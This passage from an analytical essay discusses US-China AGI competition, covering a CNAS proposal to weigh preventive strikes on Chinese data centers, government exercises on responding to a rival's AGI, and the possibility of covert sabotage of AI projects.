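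The CNAS report came closest to a threat. Stokes recommended that the United States develop a way to track performance thresholds for advanced AI, and run an exercise on when and how it might stop China from building AGI. Wilkins (2026) reported the proposal in September in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. Chinese coverage was hostile. According to 看看新闻全球眼's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), Stokes wanted American agencies to work out what intelligence a strike on Chinese data centers would require. In the headline, an AI expert attributes such talk to growing American anxiety. A think tank does not speak for the government, and the same report recommends talks with China. Still, the proposal fits the bargaining model's prediction of a preventive attack justified by an expected capability, and it came from the leading country.

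Leaders' beliefs are probably the best early sign. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to a rival's AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's normal procedures. In China, according to Delaney, a larger share of influential people doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. That doubt gives China less reason to attack, but it could also leave China more alarmed if a breakthrough proved the doubters wrong.

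The lack of known sabotage is weaker evidence for the arming model than it looks. Hendrycks and Khoja pointed out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. A government preparing to disable a foreign AI project would say nothing about it, and its early attempts might look like ordinary technical faults.
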